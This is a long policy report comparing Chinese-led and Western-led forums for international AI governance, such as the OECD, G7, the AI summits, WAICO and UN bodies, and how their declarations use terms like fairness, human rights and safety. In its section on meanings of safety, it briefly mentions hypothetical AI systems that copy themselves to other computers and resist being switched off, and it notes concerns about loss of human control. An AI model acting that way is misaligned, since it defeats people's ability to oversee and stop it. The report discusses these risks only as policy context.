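# Chinese-led and Western-led forums for governing AI: a comparison

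## The forums and who runs them

International AI governance is the effort by governments to agree on common principles, rules and institutions for artificial intelligence. Little of it is binding law, and most of it consists of declarations, codes of conduct and meetings. It takes place in a fairly small number of forums: clubs of advanced economies such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a series of summits that moves from country to country, the United Nations and, since July 2026, an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. Western governments started nearly all the early forums. China issued its own statement of principles in October 2023 and has built on it since. There are now two tracks, one Western-led and one Chinese-led, each a set of forums that the same group of governments started and mainly steers.

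It is unclear how the two tracks will develop. They could converge, with their texts becoming more alike and their memberships overlapping more each year. They could compete within one system, where governments sit in both and the sponsors vie for members and wording, but a country can follow one track's rules without breaking the other's. Or they could split into two separate systems, where a country that adopts one set of standards finds it difficult or impossible to work with the other. Governments could sign the same vague declaration in any of these cases, so the number of signatories is less informative than who drafted the text, who may join and what the members owe each other.

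### From the OECD to Shanghai, 2019–2026

The first Western-led text came from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich market democracies. In May 2019 it adopted a Recommendation on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, with five principles for trustworthy AI and five pieces of advice to governments. All OECD members and six other countries adhered to it. A month later, the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD text at its summit in Osaka. China has therefore accepted a version of the text since 2019, though it is not an OECD member.

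Canada and France then promoted a body for AI alone, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which started in June 2020 with fourteen countries, including India, and the European Union. The United States had held back at first, and when it joined, its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, justified the step as a way to counter China's use of the technology. GPAI produced expert reports and pilot projects but no rules, and in 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work.

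In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, governments turned their attention to the most capable AI models. G7 leaders met in Hiroshima that May under Japan's chairmanship and started the talks now known as the Hiroshima Process. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code.

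On 18 October, twelve days before the G7 published its code, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a statement of principles that China wrote alone, and no other government had to sign it.

On 1 and 2 November, Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. It was the third founding text to appear within two weeks, after those from Beijing and the G7. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) cites it as an example of how such texts routinely contrast AI's promise with its dangers. The declaration refers to both "enormous global opportunities" and "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

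The Bletchley summit was the first in a series. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024. Its most concrete result was a promise by sixteen companies to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their AI models. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. About sixty countries signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

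China's next step was to release its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The yearly conference is both a trade fair and a diplomatic event, and more than 800 companies exhibited there in 2025. According to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the plan calls for open sharing of AI technologies, joint research across borders and closer alignment of national regulations. The plan was part of a package of offers to other countries, which also included a new governance centre in Shanghai, an initiative on open-source AI and a Chinese early-warning system for natural disasters. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

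India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. It ended with a non-binding declaration that 88 countries and international organisations adopted. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both the United States and China endorsed it.

Li's proposal became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is distinct from WAIC, the conference where it began. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, whose briefing Mchunu summarises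 in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The title of *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is accurate only if "organization" means a body with its own treaty, because GPAI had brought governments together on AI six years earlier without one. The article also reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. The progression is fairly clear, from a Chinese statement of principles to a Chinese plan for putting them into practice, and then to an organisation with its seat in China.

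The table sets out who called each forum together and what part the two largest AI powers took in it.

| Forum or text | Date | Convener | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | OECD | Not an adherent; accepted the G20 version | Adhered |
| GPAI | June 2020 | Canada and France | Not a member | Founding member |
| Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | Japan, as chair of the G7 | Not a participant | Participant |
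| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | China | Author | No part |
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | France, with India | Signed | Did not sign |
| Action Plan | July 2025 | China | Author | No part |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | India | Endorsed | Endorsed |
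| WAICO | July 2026 | China | Founding member and host | Not a member |

Both governments endorsed the main declaration only at Bletchley and New Delhi. Both meetings belong to the summit series, and neither fits easily under the label "Western-led" or "Chinese-led".

### What makes a forum Chinese-led or Western-led

This report classifies a forum as Chinese-led or Western-led by who convened it, who drafted its texts, who pays for it and who hosts it. Convening and drafting matter most. The convener chooses the guests and sets the agenda, and the drafter writes the first version of the text, which everyone else must ask to change. Funding and hosting are weaker evidence, because a government can pay for a meeting whose course others largely set. Attendance and signatures don't count, because they show how acceptable a forum is rather than who controls it.

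All four tests give the same result on the Chinese side. China wrote the Initiative and released the Action Plan at a conference in China. Guo describes China as WAICO's initiator and host. It is unknown how far the other 37 founding members will steer the organisation, because it has hardly begun to work. In November Guo was still speaking of getting it running.

"Western" is political shorthand for the G7 governments, the European Union and close partners such as South Korea, nearly all of them OECD members. The term has little to do with geography, since Japan convenes one of the main forums. No single country leads this group as China leads the other, and Canada, France, Japan, Britain and South Korea have each taken a turn at leading. The United States took part in most of these forums but convened none of those in the table, so "Western-led" does not mean "American-led". This distinction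 has become more important. In New Delhi, Kratsios, by then director of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI, as Nolan reported, while other Western governments went on planning the next summit.

China's signature at Bletchley is the easier of the two hard cases. Britain chose the subject, place and guests, led the drafting and paid for the summit. China sent a vice-minister of science at Britain's invitation. China presumably had some influence on the wording, since Britain wanted its signature and had to offer a text it could accept. But on the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Bletchley therefore counts as Western-led, and China's signature is evidence of how much of a British text on severe risks it could accept in 2023, rather than of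 who led the summit.

The 2026 New Delhi summit is harder to classify because India belongs to neither the Chinese nor the Western camp. India is a member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that also includes China and Russia, and it presents itself as a voice of developing countries. The Indian government convened and hosted the summit and led the work on its declaration, so by the four tests the meeting was Indian-led.

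There are still reasons to count the New Delhi summit as part of the Western-led track. India was a founding member of GPAI and co-chaired the Paris summit. It took over an existing format and passed it on to a European host. The Swiss foreign ministry wrote in January that preparations for a summit in Switzerland had involved close collaboration with India (FDFA, 2026). During the New Delhi meeting, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains directed against China's AI efforts. But that decision concerned chips and does not establish India's overall policy on AI governance.

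The summit series is classified as Western-led because Western governments started it and have hosted or co-hosted most of its meetings, although since 2026 they have no longer held the chair exclusively. The label fits the New Delhi summit least well, and it would be unsafe to draw conclusions about "the West" from the New Delhi Declaration alone.

Both tracks mix old and new institutions. Natorski distinguishes existing organisations that added AI to their agendas from frameworks that governments created for AI alone. In the Western-led track, the OECD and the G7 are existing organisations, while GPAI and the summits were created for AI. Before it had an AI organisation of its own, China announced its Initiative at an infrastructure forum and pressed for a world AI body at a Pacific trade meeting.

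### The United Nations as a third place

The United Nations belongs to neither track. Almost every country is a member, and no single group of governments controls the General Assembly, so both sides have to negotiate there. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on capacity building in July, both without a vote. Capacity building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

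In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts that assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The WAICO agreement was signed in Shanghai ten days later.

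Governments from both tracks use the UN to lend weight to their own forums. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the next AI summit at the Dialogue. He also spoke there for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some forty governments, and asked for companies, researchers and civil society to have a real part in processes. Guterres attended the WAICO signing. WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organisation is independent of the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, accurately describes it as a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". This is in tension with both the agreement's commitment to the Charter and China's long-standing position that the UN should be the main channel for governing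 AI.

### After New Delhi

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are the use of AI for prosperity and the conditions for using it safely and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out both. Preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", will be open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

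Switzerland has been unusually open about how it will fund the summit. The government expects to spend nearly six million francs on organising it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and has barred sponsors from influencing the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. It needed such a rule because third-party contributions will supplement the public budget, as the foreign ministry said in January.

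In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider says the Geneva summit will build on the results of all four earlier summits and will try to bring together the work of the UN, the OECD, GPAI and others. He does not present it as a Western answer to Shanghai. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026), so two of the three summits from 2026 to 2028 will have hosts outside the Western group. If that pattern holds, "Western-led" will describe the origins of the series more accurately than its leadership.

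Two older forums that include both China and the United States also took up AI in late 2026. China chaired one and the United States the other.

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, held its leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Its digital ministers had adopted a statement on AI in Chengdu in July. On the eve of the leaders' meeting, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI. Stan (2026) noted in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* that he gave no details.

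At the APEC meeting, Xi called for digital infrastructure and the "broad application of artificial intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026). He also said that China would set up cooperation institutions for digital technology and cross-border data flows. The leaders adopted a separate document on new technologies, which Xinhua released under a title that emphasizes jobs and growth, *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). None of this is binding. In the leaders' declaration, APEC (2026) reaffirmed that it works by "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles". But consensus means that the United States accepted the documents produced under China's presidency.

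The United States chairs the G20 in 2026, and the group's leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic there. The American position became public on 1 September, when a preparatory meeting opened in North Carolina. Washington would ask the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that this is an argument about procedure, since the United States offered no rules of its own and objected to bodies that could write them. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. China had founded a new institution for governing AI less than seven weeks earlier, and its embassy would not say whether China would attend.

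Britain takes over the chair of the G20 for 2027. Prime Minister Burnham wants global standards for regulating AI to be the theme of the leaders' summit in Manchester that November, with Britain mediating between the United States and China. He conceded that a system of controls acceptable to both powers would not be easy to build. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported this in Chinese in *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), citing an article in *The Economist*.

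## Principles the declarations share and principles they do not

The two sides already share a good deal of wording, and global standards of the kind Burnham wants would presumably start from it. The oldest source is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD governments revised it in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and more thoroughly in May 2024. The second revision added passages on disinformation, misuse and the environment, and asked for ways to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven G7 principles for developers of advanced AI that build on the OECD's recommendation.

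The UK government published the declarations from the first two AI summits, the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement from the third summit, in Paris, with its list of signatories.

Three texts represent the Chinese-led track. The first is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023). Five days after Xi announced it, China's ambassador in New York sent it to the UN Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The second is the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), from that year's WAIC. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024)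 says the Declaration was meant to extend the Initiative's principles and put them into practice. The third is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), which *Special Edition* (Concordia AI, 2025) notes was issued in the conference's name and not directly by the central government. Chinese departments issued a newer plan in July 2026, but *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai government, 2026) describes it as a set of measures in eight areas, such as data and computing power.

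### The common vocabulary

The table records which terms occur in the official English texts. The OECD column follows the 2024 revision.

| Term | OECD | Hiroshima | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | Initiative 2023 | Shanghai 2024 | Action Plan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Safe or secure | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
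| Human- or people-centred | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Fair or equitable | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Transparent | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Human rights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Rule of law | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Democracy or democratic values | yes | yes | – | yes | – | once | – | – |
| National sovereignty | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
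| Equal rights for all countries | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |

The Chinese and Western declarations agree closely on some specific measures as well as on general values. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China asks developers to keep AI "under human control" and calls for a testing system based on levels of risk. The OECD also asks for human oversight, and the G7 for a risk-based approach. Governments on both sides want to protect personal data, reduce bias in the data that developers use and keep AI away from terrorists.

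Some of the gaps do not follow the divide between the two tracks. Neither the Seoul nor the Paris text contains the word "fair", and both refer to inclusion instead. China's first two texts omit "transparent", although both call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The Action Plan does include "transparent", but it replaces "people-centred" with AI "in service of humanity".

### Terms that only one side writes

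Human rights appear in all five Western-led texts and in none of the three Chinese ones. The closest phrases in the Initiative are the "rights and interests of humanity" and the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups". Neither phrase makes clear whether an individual could invoke such a right against a state.

Chinese officials leave the term "human rights" out of the texts they draft, but they evidently tolerate it in texts drafted by others. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the term three times, and the Paris statement, which describes an approach that will make AI "human rights based". The G20 principles that China accepted in 2019 also kept the OECD's request that those who build and use AI respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

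The OECD, G7 and Seoul texts include the rule of law and democratic values. Both are absent from the Bletchley and Paris texts, which China signed. British and French drafters may have left these principles out to win China's signature, but other signatories could also have objected, including Saudi Arabia at Bletchley and Cambodia in Paris. The Seoul Declaration came from a much smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, nearly all of them Western governments or close partners. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts are too few to show whether the omission was due to China's participation or to the larger number of signatories.

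The Initiative mentions "democracy" once, in a list of "humanity's common values" with which AI development should align. The G7 is more specific in the Hiroshima principles, where it tells organisations not to develop or deploy advanced systems in a way that undermines democratic values. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders also describe the rule of law and democratic values as "our shared principles".

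Even within the G7, the wording on human rights seems to have been negotiable. A version of the principles from Japan's Cabinet Office, apparently an earlier draft, bans systems that "violate human rights" and requires states to "ensure" respect for those rights. The final text still bans systems that pose substantial risks to human rights, but it drops the word "violate" and requires states only to "promote" respect.

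The principles particular to China concern relations between states. In the Initiative, China asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' "national sovereignty" and opposes using AI to intervene in their "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It says all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, along with "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". This was obviously aimed at the American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi spoke.

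The type of document explains part of this contrast. The OECD and G7 texts are mostly about how developers should behave, so one would not expect them to include a clause on non-interference. But the summit declarations are statements between governments, and they have no such clause either. The nearest equivalent in the Bletchley text is an acknowledgement that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

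China has softened its sharpest wording since 2023. The Shanghai Declaration keeps equal rights for all countries, but its only line on obstruction is a promise to "avoid technical barriers". The Action Plan has a similar line on barriers and nothing on exclusive groups. China had not given up the complaint, however. Concordia AI reported that at a ministerial meeting during the same conference, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies as one of AI's major challenges. The text was probably milder because by then China wanted other governments to join a new organisation.

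These differences affect even shared goals, such as stopping AI from spreading disinformation. In the 2024 revision, OECD governments tied that goal to "respecting freedom of expression". The Shanghai Declaration ties it to respect for "international and domestic legal frameworks". A government that censors its critics under its own laws could argue that it meets the Shanghai condition, but it would have a harder time arguing that it meets the OECD's.

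### Human-centred and people-centred

The OECD Recommendation spells out what human-centred values mean, listing dignity, privacy and the "autonomy of individuals". Under its transparency principle, people should get information that lets them challenge an output that harms them. In 2019 the values principle was headed "Human-centred values and fairness". Since 2024 its heading has named the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, which leaves less room for interpretation.

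The Initiative's "people-centered approach" aims at "increasing the wellbeing of humanity", on the premise of "ensuring social security", which here must mean the security of society rather than pensions. The approach is meant to benefit people as a whole, with public order as a precondition. The Shanghai Declaration moves further from the individual, calling for a people-centred approach in the same sentence as it demands "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries".

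If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a faulty AI system, under the OECD principles it should give her enough information to contest the decision. She could cite the Initiative's passages against bias and in favour of accountability, but the Initiative contains no procedure for complaints. A society can often pursue general welfare and also let people contest decisions, but these aims conflict when a government argues that an individual's complaint endangers social order.

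The summit declarations contain "human-centric" without a definition. Each signatory could therefore supply its own.

### Fairness between persons and between states

In the OECD and G7 texts, fairness appears alongside non-discrimination and concerns how AI systems treat people. China also uses the word in this sense. The Initiative's paragraph on "fairness and non-discrimination" covers ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender.

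In the Chinese texts, however, fairness is also something that states owe one another. The Shanghai Declaration promises "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and demands equal rights "without any form of discrimination", meaning discrimination against countries. The Action Plan likewise calls for a "fair multilateral global digital governance system".

Western governments also write about inequality between countries, but they generally treat it as a matter of assistance, under inclusion or capacity building. The OECD text states that AI may have unequal effects "within, and between societies and economies", and the Paris signatories wanted to help developing countries build AI capacities.

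If a country lacks advanced chips because it is poor, both sides' texts support helping it. If it lacks them because another government forbids the sale, that is unfair in the Chinese sense, but the Western-led texts have no term for the complaint. The two senses of fairness can also conflict. A government that bars biased hiring software from its market protects fairness between persons, but the exporting country may object to the rule as a technical barrier.

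### Anquan: safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so anyone translating a Chinese text on AI into English has to choose between the two. In English, safety usually refers to preventing harm in general, while security often implies an attacker, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) explained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change how a policy looks from abroad. The English version of the 2023 Initiative contains neither "safe" nor "safety", and describes China's goal as making AI "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Nine months later, the Shanghai Declaration had almost the same list in English, "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The Chinese word was probably *anquan* in both cases, so the new wording likely reflects a change in translation rather than a new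 Chinese interest in AI safety. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper by a Chinese think tank uses "security" throughout the title and headings, but the discussion begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English-speaking researchers would class as safety.

What governments include under "safety" matters more than how the word is translated. The safety section of the Shanghai Declaration starts with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, the manipulation of public opinion and terrorism. At Bletchley, governments applied the word above all to the most capable models, and worried about biotechnology, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Both declarations cover cybersecurity and disinformation.

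*How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argued that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Its evidence includes standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which it places under the Communist Party's propaganda department. If *anquan* includes the Party's hold on public debate, a Chinese and a British official who both endorse "safe AI" may want opposite things from a chatbot that answers political questions.

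*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes how technical and policy circles mix up "safety" and "security" in English too. One of its examples is the International AI Safety Report, which counts malicious use as a safety matter. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Germany, a member of the OECD and the G7, also has a single word for both concepts, *Sicherheit*. A linguistic comparison of the three languages, *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), found larger and more culture-related differences between these concepts than many people would expect. A single word for both is therefore weak evidence about policy in either direction.

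### Do shared words prove convergence?

Official statements often move quickly from common wording to common purpose. In the Xinhua column *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang (2025) wrote that the Action Plan reflects "broad international consensus". The argument behind such statements needs three premises:

1. The texts of both tracks use the same words for their main principles.
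2. Governments that use the same word for a principle have accepted the same commitment.
3. Governments that have accepted the same commitments are moving towards the same rules.

If all three claims hold, the Chinese-led and Western-led tracks are converging. The table shows that the declarations largely use the same words, if we exclude its lower half. The inference that they therefore make the same commitments is much weaker.

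The best-known test of that step, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), predates most of the declarations. They collected 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, the latest from April 2019, coded them by hand and grouped the results under eleven principles. No principle appears in every document, but five appear in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

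The researchers called this convergence, but they also found that the documents differed on how to interpret the principles, why they mattered, what and whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Nearly all the issuers wanted transparency, for instance, but some meant publishing source code, and others meant disclosing how data was used, a system's limits or the money invested in it.

The count also depends on how broadly the researchers drew their categories. Jobin and colleagues grouped safety with security under avoiding harm, and non-discrimination with access and distribution under justice and fairness. The Chinese and Western-led texts differ on these distinctions, but a count using the same categories would record agreement on both.

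None of the 84 documents came from a Chinese issuer, and 34 came from the United States or Britain. The researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Boyes (2019) observed that the Beijing AI Principles, by a group of Chinese institutes and companies, appeared too late for the review but seemed consistent with its eleven principles, which is another case of matching labels. According to Natorski, a later mapping largely confirmed the list and added reliability and safety to the priorities.

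The missing Chinese documents limit what the study can prove about China, but its finding still weakens the argument that shared terms show agreement. If companies and agencies in mostly rich democracies mean different things by "transparency", there is even less reason to assume that China and the G7 mean the same thing by "fairness". The finding also weakens the case for inferring rivalry from ambiguous words, because Western issuers disagree about what shared terms mean and nobody concludes from this that they are building separate systems.

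Overlap between the texts at one date cannot show that governments are moving towards the same rules. Some revisions have brought the texts closer together, and others have moved them apart. Between 2023 and 2025 China's drafters added transparency and dropped their attack on exclusive groups, which made their wording more like that of the Western-led texts. OECD governments moved the rule of law, human rights and democratic values into a heading, replacing the milder "human-centred values". A government can also endorse any of the eight texts without changing its laws.

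### What vague wording is good for

A diplomat could still defend vague declarations. Officials who disagree about what a term means may agree to use it, which gives them a subject for the next meeting and a sentence to cite to each other. On this view, a declaration should be judged by what governments later negotiate from it.

Agreeing on general principles first and adding detail later has worked within the Western-led track. The G7 based its more detailed principles on the OECD's general ones, then added a code of conduct and a system of company reports. The OECD itself first called broadly for safe systems, and five years later added a passage on overriding and decommissioning them. But these governments were already close to one another, so their experience is weak evidence of how bargaining with China would go.

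The two UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, are a better test. In Paris, China and the other signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start both, as the UN's Global Digital Compact had outlined. The Action Plan supports their "early operation", and the General Assembly created them a month after the plan's release. Neither the Paris statement nor the Action Plan specifies who should sit on the panel or what the dialogue may decide, so governments could back the bodies first and argue about those details at the UN. The common wording was probably not decisive, since the Compact had already committed governments to the bodies, but it kept the Chinese-led and Western-led forums supporting the same UN proposal.

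China's 2024 resolution on capacity building also benefited from loose wording. New Atlas reported that more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, and the Chinese diplomat Dai Bing praised it as a sign of "unity and cooperation". Capacity building can mean a training course or a data centre, so the United States and China could both support the term without deciding which they would pay for.

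The defence of vague declarations depends on somebody later asking what the words require. Otherwise a vague declaration can have the opposite effect, because governments can present signing it as the achievement. Follow-up on human rights has been thin. China signed the Paris statement in February 2025, which gave the other signatories a phrase on human rights to hold it to. The signatories named that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the occasions for following up on their commitments, but the Action Plan that came out of the conference does not mention human rights.

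## Whether China and the West traded places on safety

The Action Plan does not mention human rights but has a good deal on safety, and China released it just as Western governments were removing the word "safety" from the names of their summits and institutes. Some observers concluded that the two sides had traded places. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, published at the University of California, San Diego, calls this a reversal of the roles the two countries had played two years earlier. China Media Project thought it understandable that some scientists were placing their hopes in China, given that Washington was leaning towards isolation abroad and light rules at home.

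The exact claim is that after 2024 Western forums moved from safety to growth while China moved towards safety. It has two premises:

1. Western governments and their forums cut back their work on AI safety in favour of growth.
2. China stepped up its own work on AI safety over the same period.

China could have become more concerned with safety without the West becoming less so, or the reverse. The exchange at the Security Council is poor evidence for either change, because it was about who should govern AI. A government can reject global oversight and still safety-test dangerous models at home. China's position had not changed either, since its 2023 Initiative already supported a UN role.

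### What people mean by safety

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "safety" for three separate aims. The first is frontier safety, which means preventing severe harm from the most capable models, such as a chatbot that can teach an amateur to make a biological weapon, or that can copy itself to other computers and resist being switched off. The second is making ordinary products reliable, so that a chatbot doesn't recommend the wrong dose of a drug or rate job applicants lower because of their ethnicity. The third is controlling information, which is why Chinese regulators will also treat a chatbot's accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings as a safety failure.

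A government can do more for one of these aims and less for another in the same year. The claim that China and the West traded places is interesting mainly if it is about frontier safety, because that was the subject at Bletchley. Evidence that China tightened its rules on chatbots' political answers would not support that version of the claim.

### The agendas of the summits and the G7

The summits' names changed quickly, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit. But South Korea and Britain, which hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. The change therefore began before Donald Trump's re-election and a little earlier than the claim implies.

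The organisers of the Paris summit divided the agenda into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Severe risks came under trust. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Britain said it did not sign the summit's statement partly because the text covered national security too thinly. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups dealt with "safe and trusted AI", while the subjects of the others included skills, science and access to computing power.

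The G7 moved in the same direction. Its 2023 code of conduct advised developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. But the leaders' statement on AI at the 2025 summit in Canada was about prosperity, and the American legal publication Lawfare described it as a pivot to "an almost exclusive focus" on AI's benefits.

The first premise therefore holds for the agendas of these meetings. Some of the change reflects which governments attended, since those with few AI developers have less reason to spend two days discussing how to test frontier models. The trend may also be reversing, as Switzerland has made safe and responsible use one of two priorities for Geneva in 2027. But neither the summits nor the G7 ever tested a model, and the governments that wanted testing set up institutes to do it.

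### The safety institutes after their renaming

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body responsible for reducing risks from AI. Britain announced the first at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States followed. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, and the international network of institutes later changed its name too.

| Body | Original name | New name | Date of change | Work on advanced models since |
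|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Continues to test models and do research |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | More testing agreements with developers |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | Shared guidance on how to test |

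Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

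Critics believed that more than the name had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) quoted the complaint that ministers were "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The complaint was reasonable as far as reliability was concerned, since bias in hiring or lending software is a fault in ordinary products that harms people. It was weaker on frontier safety, because weapons and cyberattacks had been central at Bletchley and now took up more of the institute's agenda. The announcement did not mention loss of human control, which had also worried governments at Bletchley. But in July 2025 the institute started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

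In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the renamed centre to study "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and he added foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The word "demonstrable" favours harms that testers can already show over loss of control, which is harder to show before it happens. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, where it was to be industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025).

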